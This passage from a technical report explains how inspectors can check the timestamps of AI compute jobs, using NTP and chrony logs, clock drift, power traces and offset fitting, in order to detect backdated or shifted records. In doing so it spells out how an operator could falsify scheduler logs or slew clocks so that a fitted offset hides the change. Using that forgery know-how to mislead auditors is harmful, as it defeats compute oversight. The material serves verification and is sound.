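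If the operator says its machines use PTP, an offset of even 10 milliseconds between two of them needs an explanation. But the scheduler and the power-monitoring machines may still run on plain NTP, so the inspector should ask about each source separately.

### Steps, slews and how long a correction takes

A synchronization program that detects an error in a machine's clock can *step* the clock, setting it to the right time at once, or *slew* it, running it slightly fast or slow until it is right. Clock steps are unrelated to Slurm's job steps. A forward step leaves a gap in the machine's records. A backward step repeats local times and can give a job an end time before its start. Slewing keeps events in order but stretches or shrinks the recorded durations between them.

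The two most common NTP programs follow different rules. The older one, ntpd, normally slews the clock, which means correcting it gradually. According to the University of Delaware's *Clock State Machine*, ntpd steps the clock only if the error stays above 128 milliseconds for 300 seconds. If the error exceeds 1,000 seconds, ntpd exits, on the assumption that something is badly wrong. Debian's manual page for ntpd lists the same two thresholds and an option that permits one correction of any size. The operating system fixes the slew rate at 500 ppm, so each second of error takes 33 minutes to remove.

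By default, chrony slews the clock to correct errors of any size and steps it only if configured to. An example in its manual permits steps larger than a tenth of a second, but only in the first three corrections after the program starts. Its default slewing limit is 83,333 ppm (one part in twelve), which an administrator can raise to 100,000 ppm on Linux.

The time a slew takes is the size of the shift divided by the rate:

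| Shift | ntpd, at 500 ppm | chrony, at 83,333 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 33 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 1 minute | 33 hours | 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 42 days | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 83 days | 12 hours |

With its usual settings, ntpd would exit rather than start the 83-day correction. It could move a clock by an hour gradually only by following a server whose time was itself shifting, with each measured error too small to trigger a step. This could move the clock by at most five minutes in a week. If a clock controlled by ntpd moved by an hour in that week, someone must have set it by hand, changed the program's settings or used the option for one large correction. Each of these would normally leave a trace in the system log. Where chrony runs, it could have slewed the clock by the same hour in half a day.

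A fast slew is also an exception to the rule that one clock gives reliable durations. Suppose the example job ran for five hours and 40 minutes, until 14:40, while chrony was slowing the scheduler's clock at the full default rate. The clock would count only 11 minutes in every 12, so the job would appear to have lasted five hours and 12 minutes. The calculated total would be about 2,660 chip-hours instead of 2,900, which would put the job below the draft treaty's approval threshold instead of above it. Under ntpd's limit, the same job would lose only ten seconds. Before relying on a duration, the inspector should check that the clock was not slewing quickly at the time.

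### Reading the logs

Neither chrony nor ntpd writes detailed statistics unless an administrator has turned them on, so an operator who reports having none may be telling the truth. The ordinary system log should still contain the largest corrections. By default, chrony logs a message there when it starts to correct an error of more than a second. According to the University of Delaware's *ntpd System Log Messages*, ntpd logs a step as "time reset" and a long slew as "time slew", each with the number of seconds. The university also lists the event codes ntpd uses for a step, a passing spike in the measured offset, a restart, or an exit because of a large error.

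#### Two lines from ntpd

Where statistics are on, ntpd adds a line to a file called loopstats each time it updates the clock. The University of Delaware's *Monitoring Commands and Options* has this example:

`50935 75440.031 0.000006019 13.778 0.000351733 0.013380 6`

The first number is a count of days that astronomers use, and 50935 is 2 May 1998. The second is the number of seconds since midnight UTC, here 20:57:20. The measured offset was 6 microseconds. The frequency correction was 13.778 ppm, so the clock would have drifted by about 1.2 seconds a day without ntpd's correction. The next two figures measure how much the offset and frequency had been varying, and the 6 is a setting for how quickly ntpd responds to errors.

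A second file, peerstats, has a line for each reply with the address of the server that sent it, so the inspector can see which servers the machine was using and what it measured against each. A third, rawstats, contains all four timestamps of the exchange. According to *Monitoring Options*, versions of ntpd from 4.2.8p11 on also add a line to this file for each message they send.

An inspector can redo the calculation from rawstats. In the documentation's example, the last digits of the four timestamps are 574.400, 574.442, 574.442 and 575.155 seconds. The offset is −0.335 seconds and the delay is 0.754, so the true offset lies between −0.712 and +0.042. The client's clock appears to be a third of a second fast, but it may have been exactly right if the reply was delayed on its way back. One such line is weak evidence. The lines with the shortest delays are the most useful because they limit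 the offset most tightly.

NTP timestamps count seconds from the start of 1900, so T4 in the example converts to 15:09:35 on 24 December 2012. This matches the date and time at the start of the line to within six milliseconds. To keep the entry consistent, anyone who changed its time would have to change the date, the time and all four timestamps together. Two of those timestamps came from the server, and if the server belonged to an outside party that kept its own records, copies may exist where the operator can't reach them. A rawstats line from an outside server with a reliable clock is a *time anchor*, a record that pairs a local timestamp with one from a reliable outside clock for the same event.

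#### A line from chrony

The equivalent file in chrony is tracking.log. Its manual explains a sample line, dated 22 August 2017 at 13:22:36 UTC:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.15 | Address of the chosen server |
| 2 | Stratum of the local machine |
| −3.541 | Drift in ppm (the clock runs slow) |
| 0.075 | Error bound on the drift, in ppm |
| −8.621e-06 | Offset: 8.6 microseconds slow |
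| N | Normal status (a question mark would mean "not synchronized") |
| 2 | Number of servers whose measurements chrony combined |
| 2.940e-03 | Typical scatter of the combined offset: 2.9 ms |
| −2.084e-04 | Correction still to be made from the last update: 0.2 ms |
| 1.534e-02 | Total delay to the reference clock: 15.3 ms |
| 3.472e-04 | Total dispersion: 0.3 ms |
| 8.304e-03 | Greatest estimated error since the last update: 8.3 ms |

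The last value is the most useful for an error bound. It should roughly equal half the total delay plus the dispersion and the small leftover errors. Here the first two terms give 7.7 + 0.3 = 8.0 milliseconds, and the offset and the remaining correction account for most of the difference between that sum and the last value. The match is not exact because chrony takes these figures from the previous update. A fabricated log may fail this test over thousands of lines if its author invented each column separately.

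Mistakes about the sign of an offset or drift value are common because the logs use different conventions. In chrony's tracking.log, a positive offset means the clock is fast, but in chrony's file of individual measurements it means the clock is slow. A positive drift value in chrony means the clock runs fast, whereas ntpd records the correction it applies, which is positive when the clock runs slow. An inspector who mixes up these conventions will double an error when trying to remove it.

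The fast slew described above would stand out in tracking.log. If chrony were following a server slowed by one part in twelve and polling it about once a minute, a typical interval, it would have to log offsets of several seconds or a drift of tens of thousands of ppm. The sample line has an offset in microseconds and a drift below 4 ppm.

Chrony can also log how far the motherboard's battery-powered clock, which has its own crystal, is from the system clock. In the manual's example, the battery clock loses about 38 ppm. If someone slewed the system clock to a false time, the battery clock's apparent drift would change at that moment. But many Linux systems copy the system time to the battery clock every 11 minutes, which makes the comparison useless.

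### Drift as a fingerprint

The drift column is the hardest part of a synchronization log to invent, because its values depend on the quartz crystal that sets the pace of the computer's clock, and no two crystals vibrate at quite the same rate. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, measured the drift (which they call "skew") of 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. The values ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm. Each machine stayed close to its own value, with its highest and lowest daily estimates differing by 0.71 ppm on average and never by more than 5.32 ppm. The estimates for a laptop that they moved between networks on both coasts of North America stayed within 0.67 ppm of one another.

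If a log shows a machine's clock drifting at 12 ppm in March and −20 ppm in April, the change needs an explanation. The operator may have replaced the motherboard, or the machine may have restarted, since some operating systems remeasure the speed of their clock hardware at each restart and get a slightly different result. Comparing drift over time works poorly for virtual machines, which share a physical computer and make up much of the rented cloud, because Kohno and colleagues found that the drift of five of them on one computer was large and unsteady.

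The inspector can also test the log against the hardware. If the machine is still there, its drift today should be near the value in last year's log, because ageing usually changes a crystal's frequency by no more than a few ppm a year. The operator has to let the inspector measure the clock without correction, or at least watch while the time program runs.

Drift is much weaker evidence of which machine produced a record. A mismatch can rule a machine out, but a match doesn't identify it, because other machines may have similar drift. Kohno and colleagues could not tell some of the 69 PCs apart. They estimated that an observer of internet traffic would gain about six bits of information from a machine's drift, enough to sort machines into 64 groups, whereas a large data center has thousands of servers. Polčák and Franková (2014), in *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*,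 concluded from the spread of values in a real network that precise identification is "hard or even impossible".

Two later findings weaken the method further. The first is that NTP can mask drift. Kohno and colleagues measured drift from a counter in network traffic that NTP did not correct on the systems they tested. Polčák, Jirásek and Matoušek (2014) found in *Comment on "Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting"* that Linux machines running NTP had become immune to this technique, so an inspector measuring drift from the network would now see mostly the corrected clock. The synchronization log doesn't have this problem, because the correction it records is the drift.

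Imitation is a more serious problem. *Device Fingerprinting in Wireless Networks* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) describes work by Arackaparambil and others on a scheme for detecting fake wireless access points by their clock drift. When a device synchronized itself to a genuine access point, it took on the same drift, and the scheme could no longer reliably tell the two apart. The researchers proposed using finer irregularities in the timestamps instead. Copying a drift value into a text file is even easier, and an operator has plenty of genuine logs to copy from.

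#### Temperature and load

A forger has to reproduce changes in drift as well as its average. According to chrony's manual, those changes come mainly from the crystal's temperature. In one of its sample settings, a rise of one degree Celsius requires a correction of 0.183 ppm. At that rate, a log as precise as the tracking line above (0.075 ppm) could reveal a temperature change of about half a degree.

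Computers get warmer when they work harder, so clock drift partly reflects load. Steven Murdoch demonstrated this in *Hot or Not* (2006) with an attack on Tor, a network that hides where its servers are. He sent a hidden server bursts of requests, which heated it, and looked for a machine whose drift changed in the same pattern. The example job's 64 servers should similarly warm up soon after 09:00 and cool after the job ended, and each server's log might show a small change in drift at those times. If the changes came half an hour late, or never came, the logs would conflict with the declared times.

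It is uncertain how well this works on AI servers. Murdoch's test is 20 years old, and liquid cooling or a crystal far from the chips could weaken the effect. Some machines have oscillators that compensate for temperature, and chrony can do the same in software if it has a temperature sensor reading. Room temperature also varies over the day. An inspector would need to see the pattern on jobs with undisputed times before concluding anything from its absence.

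An operator with enough skill and preparation could fake a synchronization log by simulating a base drift for each machine, realistic noise and a response to temperature that fits the claimed workload. No statistical test is certain to expose such a log. But faking one would take far more work than editing a start time, and the log would have to agree with temperature readings, power traces and any outside server's records for every machine involved. Synchronization logs are therefore good evidence against someone who altered a few records afterward, but much weaker against an operator who planned the deception from the start.

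### When the operator runs the time server

If a site's machines take their time from a server that the operator runs, their logs record only the difference between each machine's clock and the server's. An offset of 6 microseconds shows that a client agreed closely with the server, but both could have been an hour wrong. The clients' logs therefore can't be used to detect a shift that affects the server and its clients equally.

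NTP's safeguards don't help much here. A client can't outvote a false server if all its servers belong to the same operator. The stratum, total delay and total dispersion also come from the server, so the "greatest error" the client calculates is only as reliable as the figures it received.

A server may give out the wrong time for legitimate reasons. On a network with no outside connection, the machines may only need to agree with one another, and chrony has a mode that makes a server appear synchronized to its clients even if it has never synchronized with anything. Another setting makes the server correct its time gradually so that clients can follow. One recommended configuration spreads a leap second over more than 17 hours, during which the served time is wrong by up to a second. According to the manual, such a server is "intentionally not serving its best estimate of the true time".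 An inspector should look for both settings in the server's configuration file and ask about them before treating a wrong site clock as a sign of bad faith.

The operator may also be a victim, since an outsider can interfere with synchronization or use a radio transmitter to jam or imitate satellite signals. Heinzl and Nissl note that secure synchronization makes attacks on clocks harder.

The most important log at such a site is the time server's own, which should contain its measurements of the satellite receiver and of any outside servers. But the operator can write to that log too. The inspector can get better evidence by using their own computer to request the time from the site's server at regular intervals. Each reply carries T2 and T3 from the operator's clock, and the inspector's computer adds T1 and T4 from a clock the inspector trusts. The inspector then holds a series of time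 anchors, which take only a few small messages an hour to collect. The operator could program the server to send the correct time to the inspector but a false time to the site's own machines, so the inspector should sometimes take the same measurement from an ordinary machine on the site.

### What authenticated time adds

Mills's specification makes authentication optional, and much NTP traffic has none. Without it, a client cannot verify that a reply came from the server it queried. Network Time Security (NTS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8915, solves this problem. The client first makes an encrypted connection to the server, checks its certificate and agrees on secret keys. Both sides then use the keys to protect the NTP messages, so nobody in between can forge or alter one unnoticed. If chrony has both authenticated and unauthenticated servers, by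 default it does not follow the unauthenticated ones when they disagree with a majority of the authenticated ones.

NTS can't stop an operator from running an authenticated server with the wrong time, or someone on the network from delaying messages. If an attacker delays replies but not requests, the client's estimate of its clock offset shifts by half the added delay. The measured round-trip delay also grows, so the client may reject the reply.

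A more important limit of NTS for inspections is that an operator can't use a saved exchange to prove to an inspector what the server sent. The client can check that a reply is genuine when it arrives, but it could also forge one because it shares the same secret keys as the server.

Roughtime, a protocol that began at Google, was designed to provide such proof. The client sends a random number, and the server signs a reply containing that number, the time and a margin of error. Anyone with the server's public key can check the signature later. The client can also build each new number from the previous server's reply, which proves the order in which it received the replies. If a later reply gives an earlier time, by more than the margins of error allow, the client can prove that at least one of the servers was wrong.

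The protocol aims only for accuracy within seconds, which is too coarse for running a cluster but enough to detect a one-hour shift. An operator whose machines collected signed replies every few minutes could not forge earlier replies later without a server's help. The operator could still record a false local time beside a genuine reply, because the signature doesn't cover the local clock. To guard against this, the machine can derive the number it sends from a hash of its own log entry, which makes the reply a signed timestamp for that entry.

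## Putting the records on one timeline

Few sites can supply a synchronization log for every clock. A rack power unit may keep none, and an operator may have discarded an old server's logs along with the server. For these sources, the inspector has to estimate the clock offset from events that another source also recorded.

The steps have a natural order: keep the raw values, note each source's format and time zone, pair the events, estimate the offset, fit the drift, look for jumps, and examine any remaining disagreement. Skipping ahead causes mistakes. For example, an inspector who fits the drift before sorting out the time zones may mistake a change to summer time for a fast clock.

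### The blackout of 2003

Investigators had to align records on a large scale after the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to parts of the midwestern and northeastern United States and eastern Canada. A joint US-Canadian government task force collected more than 10,000 files from the companies involved. The files covered over 800 events, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down, most of them between 16:06 and 16:12.

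The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003) attributes the inaccurate timestamps to backlogs on some of the computers that recorded events and to some clocks not being calibrated to the national time standard. A badly set clock shifts all its entries by the same amount, so a single offset can correct them. This doesn't work for a backlog, because it makes entries late by varying amounts.

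Robertson and Boston wrote in 2023 that timestamps from the blackout differed by several minutes between control areas, and that reconstructing the sequence of events took three months. According to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, the recorded times of some simultaneous events were as much as seven minutes apart. That is longer than the main part of the blackout lasted, so sorting the entries by timestamp alone could have put effects before their causes.

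The investigators first identified the events with accurate timestamps, then used them to check the timestamps of other events against several sources. When a line between two substations disconnects, for instance, recorders at both ends should register it at almost the same moment. If one recorder has a reliable clock, the difference between the two timestamps gives the other clock's offset. Four weeks after the blackout, the task force could determine the order in which four lines between Pennsylvania and New York had disconnected, all within four seconds of each other, but it still could not time some other events to the exact second. It later recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronized recorders.

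An inspector can work outward from reliable times in the same way, but agreement between records is weaker evidence at a data center, because a single operator may write nearly all of them. The blackout records came from many companies, which would have found it hard to coordinate a false story.

### Raw values, formats and time zones

Inspectors should store every timestamp exactly as the source gave it and put the converted time in a separate column, in case they need to redo the conversion. *SoK: Timeline Based Event Reconstruction for Digital Forensics* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) lists different formats, resolutions and time-zone settings among the difficulties of building a timeline. It adds that formats can change over time, so a log that spans a software update may need two conversion rules. Spreadsheet programs are a particular risk because they can reformat dates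 when they open a file and lose the original values when they save it.

In the following invented example, five sources record the start of the 512-chip job at 09:00 US Eastern time on 2 March 2026:

| Source | Raw value | Format and time zone | Time in UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 2026-03-02T09:00:00 | US Eastern, whole seconds | 14:00:00 |
| Rack unit | 1772460021 | Seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC | 14:00:21 |
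| Switch log | Mar 2 14:00:01 | UTC according to the device's settings, no year | 14:00:01 |
| Utility meter | 03/02/2026 09:15 | US Eastern, end of a 15-minute interval | 14:00 to 14:15 |
| Cloud bill | 2026-03-02T14:00:00Z | UTC, start of an hour | 14:00 to 15:00 |

The utility's date could mean 2 March or 3 February, depending on the country's date format, and only a neighboring entry such as 03/13/2026 would settle it. The inspector should also note which records share a clock. If one server's clock stamps both its power and temperature readings, the two records have the same offset. Estimating a separate offset for each could hide a disagreement between them.

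#### The MIT Supercloud records

The public records of the MIT Supercloud cluster contain a time-zone difference of several hours. They cover 224 servers with two Nvidia V100 chips each, from February to October 2021. The site recorded each chip's power ten times a second while the chip was working on a job, and Slurm recorded when each job started and ended. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* needed both records on one timeline to build its forecasts.

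The researchers matched the start and end times of jobs in the scheduler's records and the chip readings. The chip readings were five hours behind the scheduler's times before 14 March 2021 and four hours behind from then on. The scheduler recorded UTC and the chip readings used US Eastern time, which is five hours behind UTC in winter and four in summer. Most of the United States put its clocks forward on 14 March that year, which strongly supports this explanation. The researchers added five hours to the earlier chip readings and four to the later ones.

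One check was to divide the number of chips with power readings in each minute by the number that the scheduler had allocated to jobs. This ratio should be about 1 if the records are complete and correctly aligned. Its median was 1.00, and it was at least 0.86 in 90% of minutes.

This check is good at finding missing data but poor at finding small timing errors, because jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of the chip-hours. If the correction had been an hour off, a 24-hour job would still have appeared in both records for 23 hours, and the ratio would have stayed near 1 most of the time. The matched job times are therefore much better evidence for the offsets than the ratio. An inspector would also want to know about the minutes with low ratios, because with 350 chips allocated, a typical number later in the period, a ratio of 0.86 means that 49 chips had no power reading.

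### Pairing events

The best events for aligning two sources are ones that must appear in both and are hard to confuse with other events. For example, when the 512-chip job starts, the total power draw of its 64 servers should rise by about 400 kilowatts. Matching the job's start to that rise is more reliable if the servers had been idle for several minutes and no other job started on the same circuit.

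On a busy cluster, a program that matches each job to the nearest rise in power can hide a false start time. If someone changed a job's recorded start by ten minutes, the program may match it to a rise caused by a different job. The inspector should instead pair jobs with power rises by machine name and the size of the change, before looking at the time difference. They should also list the pairs they reject and the reason for each, because a pair that fits badly could be evidence of tampering.

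Planned shutdowns help align records because they affect many of them at once. The Supercloud cluster emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, probably for maintenance. At a site with a similar routine, the scheduler, power meters and network devices should all show each shutdown. Network faults are harder to use. *ClusterRCA* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes supercomputers whose monitoring systems read the network counters only once a minute to save computing power, although faults spread between machines much faster than that. An inspector can't use such counters to align two machines to the second, but the machines' event logs may have finer timestamps.

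### Comparing whole traces

An inspector can also estimate the offset without picking out events, by comparing the scheduler's count of busy chips with the entire power trace. The usual method is *cross-correlation*. A program shifts one series in time by many different amounts and calculates how closely the two series rise and fall together at each shift. The shift with the highest correlation is the estimated offset.

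Cross-correlation needs no judgment about which rise belongs to which job, and it can quickly find an offset of several hours. It is less suitable for fine alignment:

- It gives one offset for the whole period. Drift blurs the result, and a clock step can produce two competing answers.
- It includes the typical delay between a job's start and the rise in power, and counts that delay as part of the offset.
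- A repeating workload can give a wrong answer. If a site runs the same jobs every day, a shift of 24 hours may fit almost as well as the correct one.
- Power also changes for reasons that the scheduler does not record. On Supercloud, changes in the number of allocated chips explained only 31% of the variance in power changes over five-minute periods. The rest came from changes within running jobs.

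A more serious weakness for forensic work is that one false entry among thousands barely affects the correlation. Cross-correlation is therefore best for finding the rough offset, perhaps week by week. The inspector can then pair individual events to refine that offset and test each entry.

### Fitting the offset and drift

Each pair of events gives a difference *D*, which here is the meter's time minus the scheduler's time. If the two clocks differ by *a* seconds at the start of the period and drift apart at a rate *b*, then an event at time *t* gives

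*D = a + bt + w*,

where *w* is the delay between the scheduler's start entry and the meter reading that first shows the rise. The delay includes any booting or set-up time, the sensor's response and the wait for the next reading. It varies from job to job, but it can't be negative because the chips cannot begin a job before the scheduler starts it.

*Least squares*, the familiar way to fit a line, runs the line through the middle of the points, so it counts the average delay as part of the offset. Suppose a program reads a rack unit every 30 seconds, jobs start at random moments and there is no other delay. The first reading to show each rise will be 15 seconds late on average, so a least-squares fit will put the offset about 15 seconds too high, no matter how many jobs the inspector includes.

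The shortest delays give a much better estimate. Under the same assumptions, the shortest delay among *n* jobs averages *30 / (n + 1)* seconds, which is 2.7 seconds for ten jobs and 0.3 seconds for 100. A line along the lower edge of the points would therefore be nearly right. But this works only if the delays vary. If jobs always start on the hour and the program always reads the meter at 20 seconds past the minute, every delay will be 20 seconds.

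Moon, Skelly and Towsley (1998) developed this approach for messages between computers in *Estimation and Removal of Clock Skew from Network Delay Measurements*. They use "skew" for what this report calls drift. In one of their traces, the receiver's timestamp minus the sender's ranged from 31.15 to 31.5 seconds. The smallest differences rose by about 100 milliseconds over 70 minutes, a drift of about 24 ppm. Congestion could have raised the largest differences, but it was unlikely to raise the smallest ones so steadily.

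Their method finds the line that lies below every point but as close to the points as possible. In the notation above, it chooses *a* and *b* to minimize the sum of *D − a − bt* over all points, while keeping each value from being negative. In simulations, its estimates were unbiased and varied less than those of existing methods.

A lower-edge fit depends on only a few points, so a single entry that is falsely early can pull the whole line down. The inspector should refit the line without each point that touches it, one at a time, and check whether the result changes much. The method is unsuitable if delays can push *D* in both directions, for example when both sources record events late by varying amounts. Least squares or a median-based fit is then safer.

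With either method, a slow change in delays can look like clock drift. Moon and colleagues assumed all messages were the same size, because steadily growing messages would take longer and longer to send. Similarly, if a site's set-up scripts take a little longer each week, the meter's clock will appear to run fast relative to the scheduler's.

Measuring drift also takes time. If each measured difference between two clocks may be off by a second, measurements taken a day apart could give a drift that is wrong by as much as 23 ppm, more than most clocks drift. With measurements 30 days apart, the error would be less than 1 ppm. If NTP controls both clocks, there should be no lasting drift between them, so finding one gives an inspector reason to check whether synchronization was working.

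#### Separating the offset from the delay

Fitting a line gives the drift, but it can't fully separate the offset from the delay. In the trace that Moon and colleagues describe, most of the 31.15 seconds was presumably a difference between the clocks, but some of it was the minimum time a message needed to travel, and it's impossible to tell how much from messages in only one direction.

Freris, Graham and Kumar (2011) proved in *Fundamental Limits on Synchronizing Clocks Over Networks* that timestamps from messages sent in both directions are enough to determine the relative rates of all the clocks and the round-trip delay between any two, but not all the offsets and one-way delays. NTP therefore has to assume that messages take the same time in each direction.

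The starts and ends of jobs can serve as messages in opposite directions between a scheduler and a meter. The chips begin work after the scheduler records a job's start and, if the job finishes on its own, stop before the scheduler records its end. The starts therefore put an upper limit on the offset between the two clocks, and such ends put a lower limit on it.

Suppose a program reads the meter every second and stamps each reading precisely, the sensor takes up to a second to respond, and the scheduler rounds its times down to the whole second. In an invented set of jobs from one afternoon, the smallest difference at a start is 3.4 seconds, so the meter's clock is at most 3.4 seconds ahead of the scheduler's. The largest difference at an end is 5.0 seconds. The wait for a reading, the sensor's response and the rounding together add at most 3 seconds, so the meter's clock is at least 2.0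 seconds ahead.

The inspector should leave out canceled jobs, because the chips may keep working for 30 seconds or more after the job's recorded end. The inspector should also leave out jobs followed immediately by other work on the same machines, because power may not fall when they end.

### Looking for jumps and examining what is left

The *residuals* are the differences between the points and the line the inspector has fitted to them. Graphing them over time can show what kind of problem to look for. If one clock stepped, all the later points will move up or down together. If it slewed, the points will slope for a while. A single point far from its neighbors suggests a problem with that entry. Moon and colleagues mention systems without NTP that reset their clocks by a scheduled command every few hours, which would produce a regular sawtooth.

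In the following invented example, a meter and a scheduler both record tenths of a second, and the same job starts every morning. The inspector fits a least-squares line to the first four days and uses it to predict the fifth:

| Day | Meter minus scheduler (s) | Fitted line (s) | Residual (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.93 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.77 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.61 | −0.01 |
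| 5 | 66.0 | 6.45 | 59.55 |

The line rises by 0.84 seconds a day, or about 9.7 ppm, which is an ordinary drift for a computer clock. The offset on the fifth day should be about 6.5 seconds but is 66, so it appears that either the scheduler's time is a minute too early or the meter's is a minute too late.

If the inspector had included the fifth day in the least-squares fit, the drift would have come out at 12.75 seconds a day, or 148 ppm. The residuals would have been 23.8 seconds on the fifth day and −23.8 on the fourth, so the correct fourth-day entry would have looked as bad as the wrong fifth-day one. A line along the lower edge of all five points would still have given 0.85 seconds a day, because an entry that makes the difference too large hardly affects it. But the lower-edge fit would have failed badly if the fifth day's difference had been a minute too small.

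The inspector should next check the difference between the two records at the end of the same job. If it is back to about 6.5 seconds, the clocks were probably fine and only the start is unusual. If it is still 66 seconds, one of the clocks probably stepped between the fourth and fifth mornings, and the following days should show the same extra minute. A third source, such as the job's network traffic, may show whether the scheduler's clock or the meter's changed.

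Both entries may also be correct, and the delay may have been a minute longer that morning. On a cluster that puts idle machines to sleep, the servers may have needed a minute to wake up, and their boot messages would show this. If the inspector finds no such cause, they have a discrepancy to raise with the operator but have not yet shown that anyone forged a time.

The inspector should write down the result as a *clock hypothesis*, a stated history of a clock's offsets and adjustments that others can test against its timestamps. In the example, it might read, "The meter's clock was 3.1 seconds ahead of the scheduler's on day 1 and gained 0.84 seconds a day, with no steps." The fifth morning contradicts this hypothesis. The inspector could add a one-minute step to remove the contradiction, but then all later entries should also be a minute out, which is easy to check.

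### How a fitted offset can hide a forgery

The main danger of this procedure is that it can remove the very evidence the inspector is looking for. If an operator subtracts *c* seconds from every entry in the scheduler's log, each difference becomes

*D = (a + c) + bt + w*.

The fit will return *a + c* as the offset and leave the same residuals as before. The forged log will look like an unaltered log from a clock that was *c* seconds slow, even if *c* is half an hour. More data will not expose the forgery, because every pair contains the same shift.

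Suppose a rule takes effect at midnight UTC and a large training run starts at 00:20. The operator subtracts 30 minutes from every time in that month's scheduler log, so the run appears to have started at 23:50, before the rule applied. The inspector compares the log with a power meter, finds a constant 30-minute difference and concludes that one of the clocks was wrong.

The result depends on which clock the inspector trusts. If they adjust the meter to match the scheduler, the run stays at 23:50 and the forgery succeeds. If they adjust the scheduler to match a meter that the utility keeps on UTC, the run moves back to 00:20. The timeline is then correct, but the inspector may still have mistaken a deliberate change for a clock error.

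The fitted offset therefore needs support from outside the pairs that produced it. A synchronization log may provide it. If the scheduler's log shows that NTP kept its clock within ten milliseconds of an outside server all month, a 30-minute offset can't be a clock error on that machine. The job entries, the synchronization log or the meter's times must be wrong. A time anchor from a reliable outside clock gives stronger support, provided it can be used to check the clock that produced the disputed entries. The Supercloud offsets were instead supported by the fact that they matched the known difference between two time zones and changed on the right day.

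Inspectors can also limit how much the fit can explain. If the operator says NTP controls a machine's clock, inspectors can decide before looking at the results to count any offset above the half-second allowance in the earlier table as a discrepancy. It also helps to fit the line to jobs whose times nobody has a reason to falsify, then test the disputed jobs against it, as the invented example did with its fifth day. This can expose a forger who changed only the important entries, but not one who shifted the entire log.

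Allowing for drift and jumps can also hide false times. An operator who shifts entries by one more second each day produces an apparent drift of 11.6 ppm, well within the range that Kohno and colleagues measured on ordinary PCs. After a year, the entries would be six minutes off. If the inspector allows jumps wherever they improve the fit, the operator can shift a single day's entries, and the shift will look like a clock that stepped in the morning and back at night. With enough jumps, a fit could match any set of timestamps. Each jump should therefore have its own evidence, such as a "time reset" message in the system log, and should affect everything the clock stamped during the period.

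Without a synchronization log or outside clock, the inspector can still use the fit to check durations and find entries that don't match the rest. But the inspector should report the offset as unverified and should not use the adjusted times to decide whether a run began before or after midnight.

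## How backdated and shifted entries show up

A hypothesis about a clock is useful only if some timestamp could prove it wrong. For example, an inspector who hypothesizes that the scheduler's clock was within half a second of UTC all month needs to know which entries would contradict that hypothesis and which kinds of tampering would leave no contradiction.

### Two tests that need no outside clock

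Willassen (2008), in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, offers two tests for timestamps that come from a single clock. He writes the clock's reading as

*c(t) = b(t) + d(t)*,

where *b(t)* is the reading of an ideal reference clock at moment *t*, and *d(t)* is the clock's deviation from it, or its offset. A clock hypothesis gives a value of *d(t)* for every moment in the period. Subtracting that value from a timestamp gives the time of the event by the reference clock.

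Test A uses pairs of events in which one could not have happened without the other. If the corrected time of the cause is later than the corrected time of its effect, the hypothesis is false. Equal times pass the test, because a clock that shows only whole seconds can give both events the same reading.

In Willassen's example, one clock stamped four events:

| Event | Timestamp |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January 2003, 12:46:34 |
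| 2 | 21 April 2004, 10:22:38 |
| 3 | 9 February 2003, 22:16:04 |
| 4 | 12 December 2002, 02:46:32 |

Event 2 depended on event 1, and event 4 depended on event 3. The hypothesis is that the clock was always right, so *d(t)* is zero throughout. Events 1 and 2 are consistent with this, but event 4 has a timestamp almost 60 days earlier than event 3's, so the hypothesis is false. The timestamps would be consistent with a new hypothesis that someone set the clock back by 60 days between events 3 and 4.

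Test B rejects a hypothesis if any timestamp has a value that the clock would never have shown under that hypothesis. Suppose a synchronization log records that the clock stepped forward from 09:10 to 09:40. The clock never showed 09:25, so a job entry with that time contradicts the log. A forger who makes up a start time weeks later could easily pick a time in such a gap.

Too little precision can also reveal a forged timestamp. Some tools for forging file times left times in whole seconds where the computer would have recorded nanoseconds, according to research by Galhuber and Luh cited in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024).

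Willassen treats a timestamp as a copy of the clock's reading at the time of the event. But a forger can write a time that no clock supplied, so a failed test in an inspection proves only that the hypothesis and the entries can't both be true, not that the clock was wrong.

Passing the tests doesn't prove a hypothesis about the clock. Willassen calls a hypothesis "consistent" if no test has refuted it and "correct" if it matches the clock at every moment, which nobody could verify without having watched the clock throughout. A consistent hypothesis gains support as the number of linked events grows. If a scheduler handles 10,000 jobs in a month, and each was submitted before it started, started before it ended, and received its number before the next job did, the inspector has about 30,000 pairs of events to test.

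When different clocks timestamp a cause and its effect, the corrected times are inconsistent only if the effect's time is earlier than the cause's by more than the sum of the two error bounds.

### How large a shift has to be

A clock can be wrong without its timestamps placing any effect before its cause. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how large an offset must be to reverse that order in one system. They ran a language model as a chain of five stages, each on its own server. The stages produced requests, prepared them, ran the model, processed its output and monitored the results. They synchronized the servers' clocks to within a millisecond, then added an offset only to the model stage's timestamps.

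Offsets of up to 3 milliseconds produced no impossible intervals. By 5 milliseconds there were clear ones, mostly cases where the next stage had apparently received output before the model stage sent it. The system's throughput hardly changed and its answers remained correct, so an engineer watching only its performance would have noticed nothing. The results were similar with two different messaging systems.

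The threshold depends on the shortest real delay between the two events. The model took hundreds of milliseconds to produce its output, but the impossible intervals were between sending a message and receiving it, which took only a few milliseconds. If a false offset makes the sending time 5 milliseconds too late, a message that took 4 milliseconds appears to arrive before it was sent, while one that took 6 still looks normal. A wrong clock stamps thousands of messages, and the error shows up first in the fastest ones. If a forger changes only one entry, the inspector has to rely on the delays around that entry.

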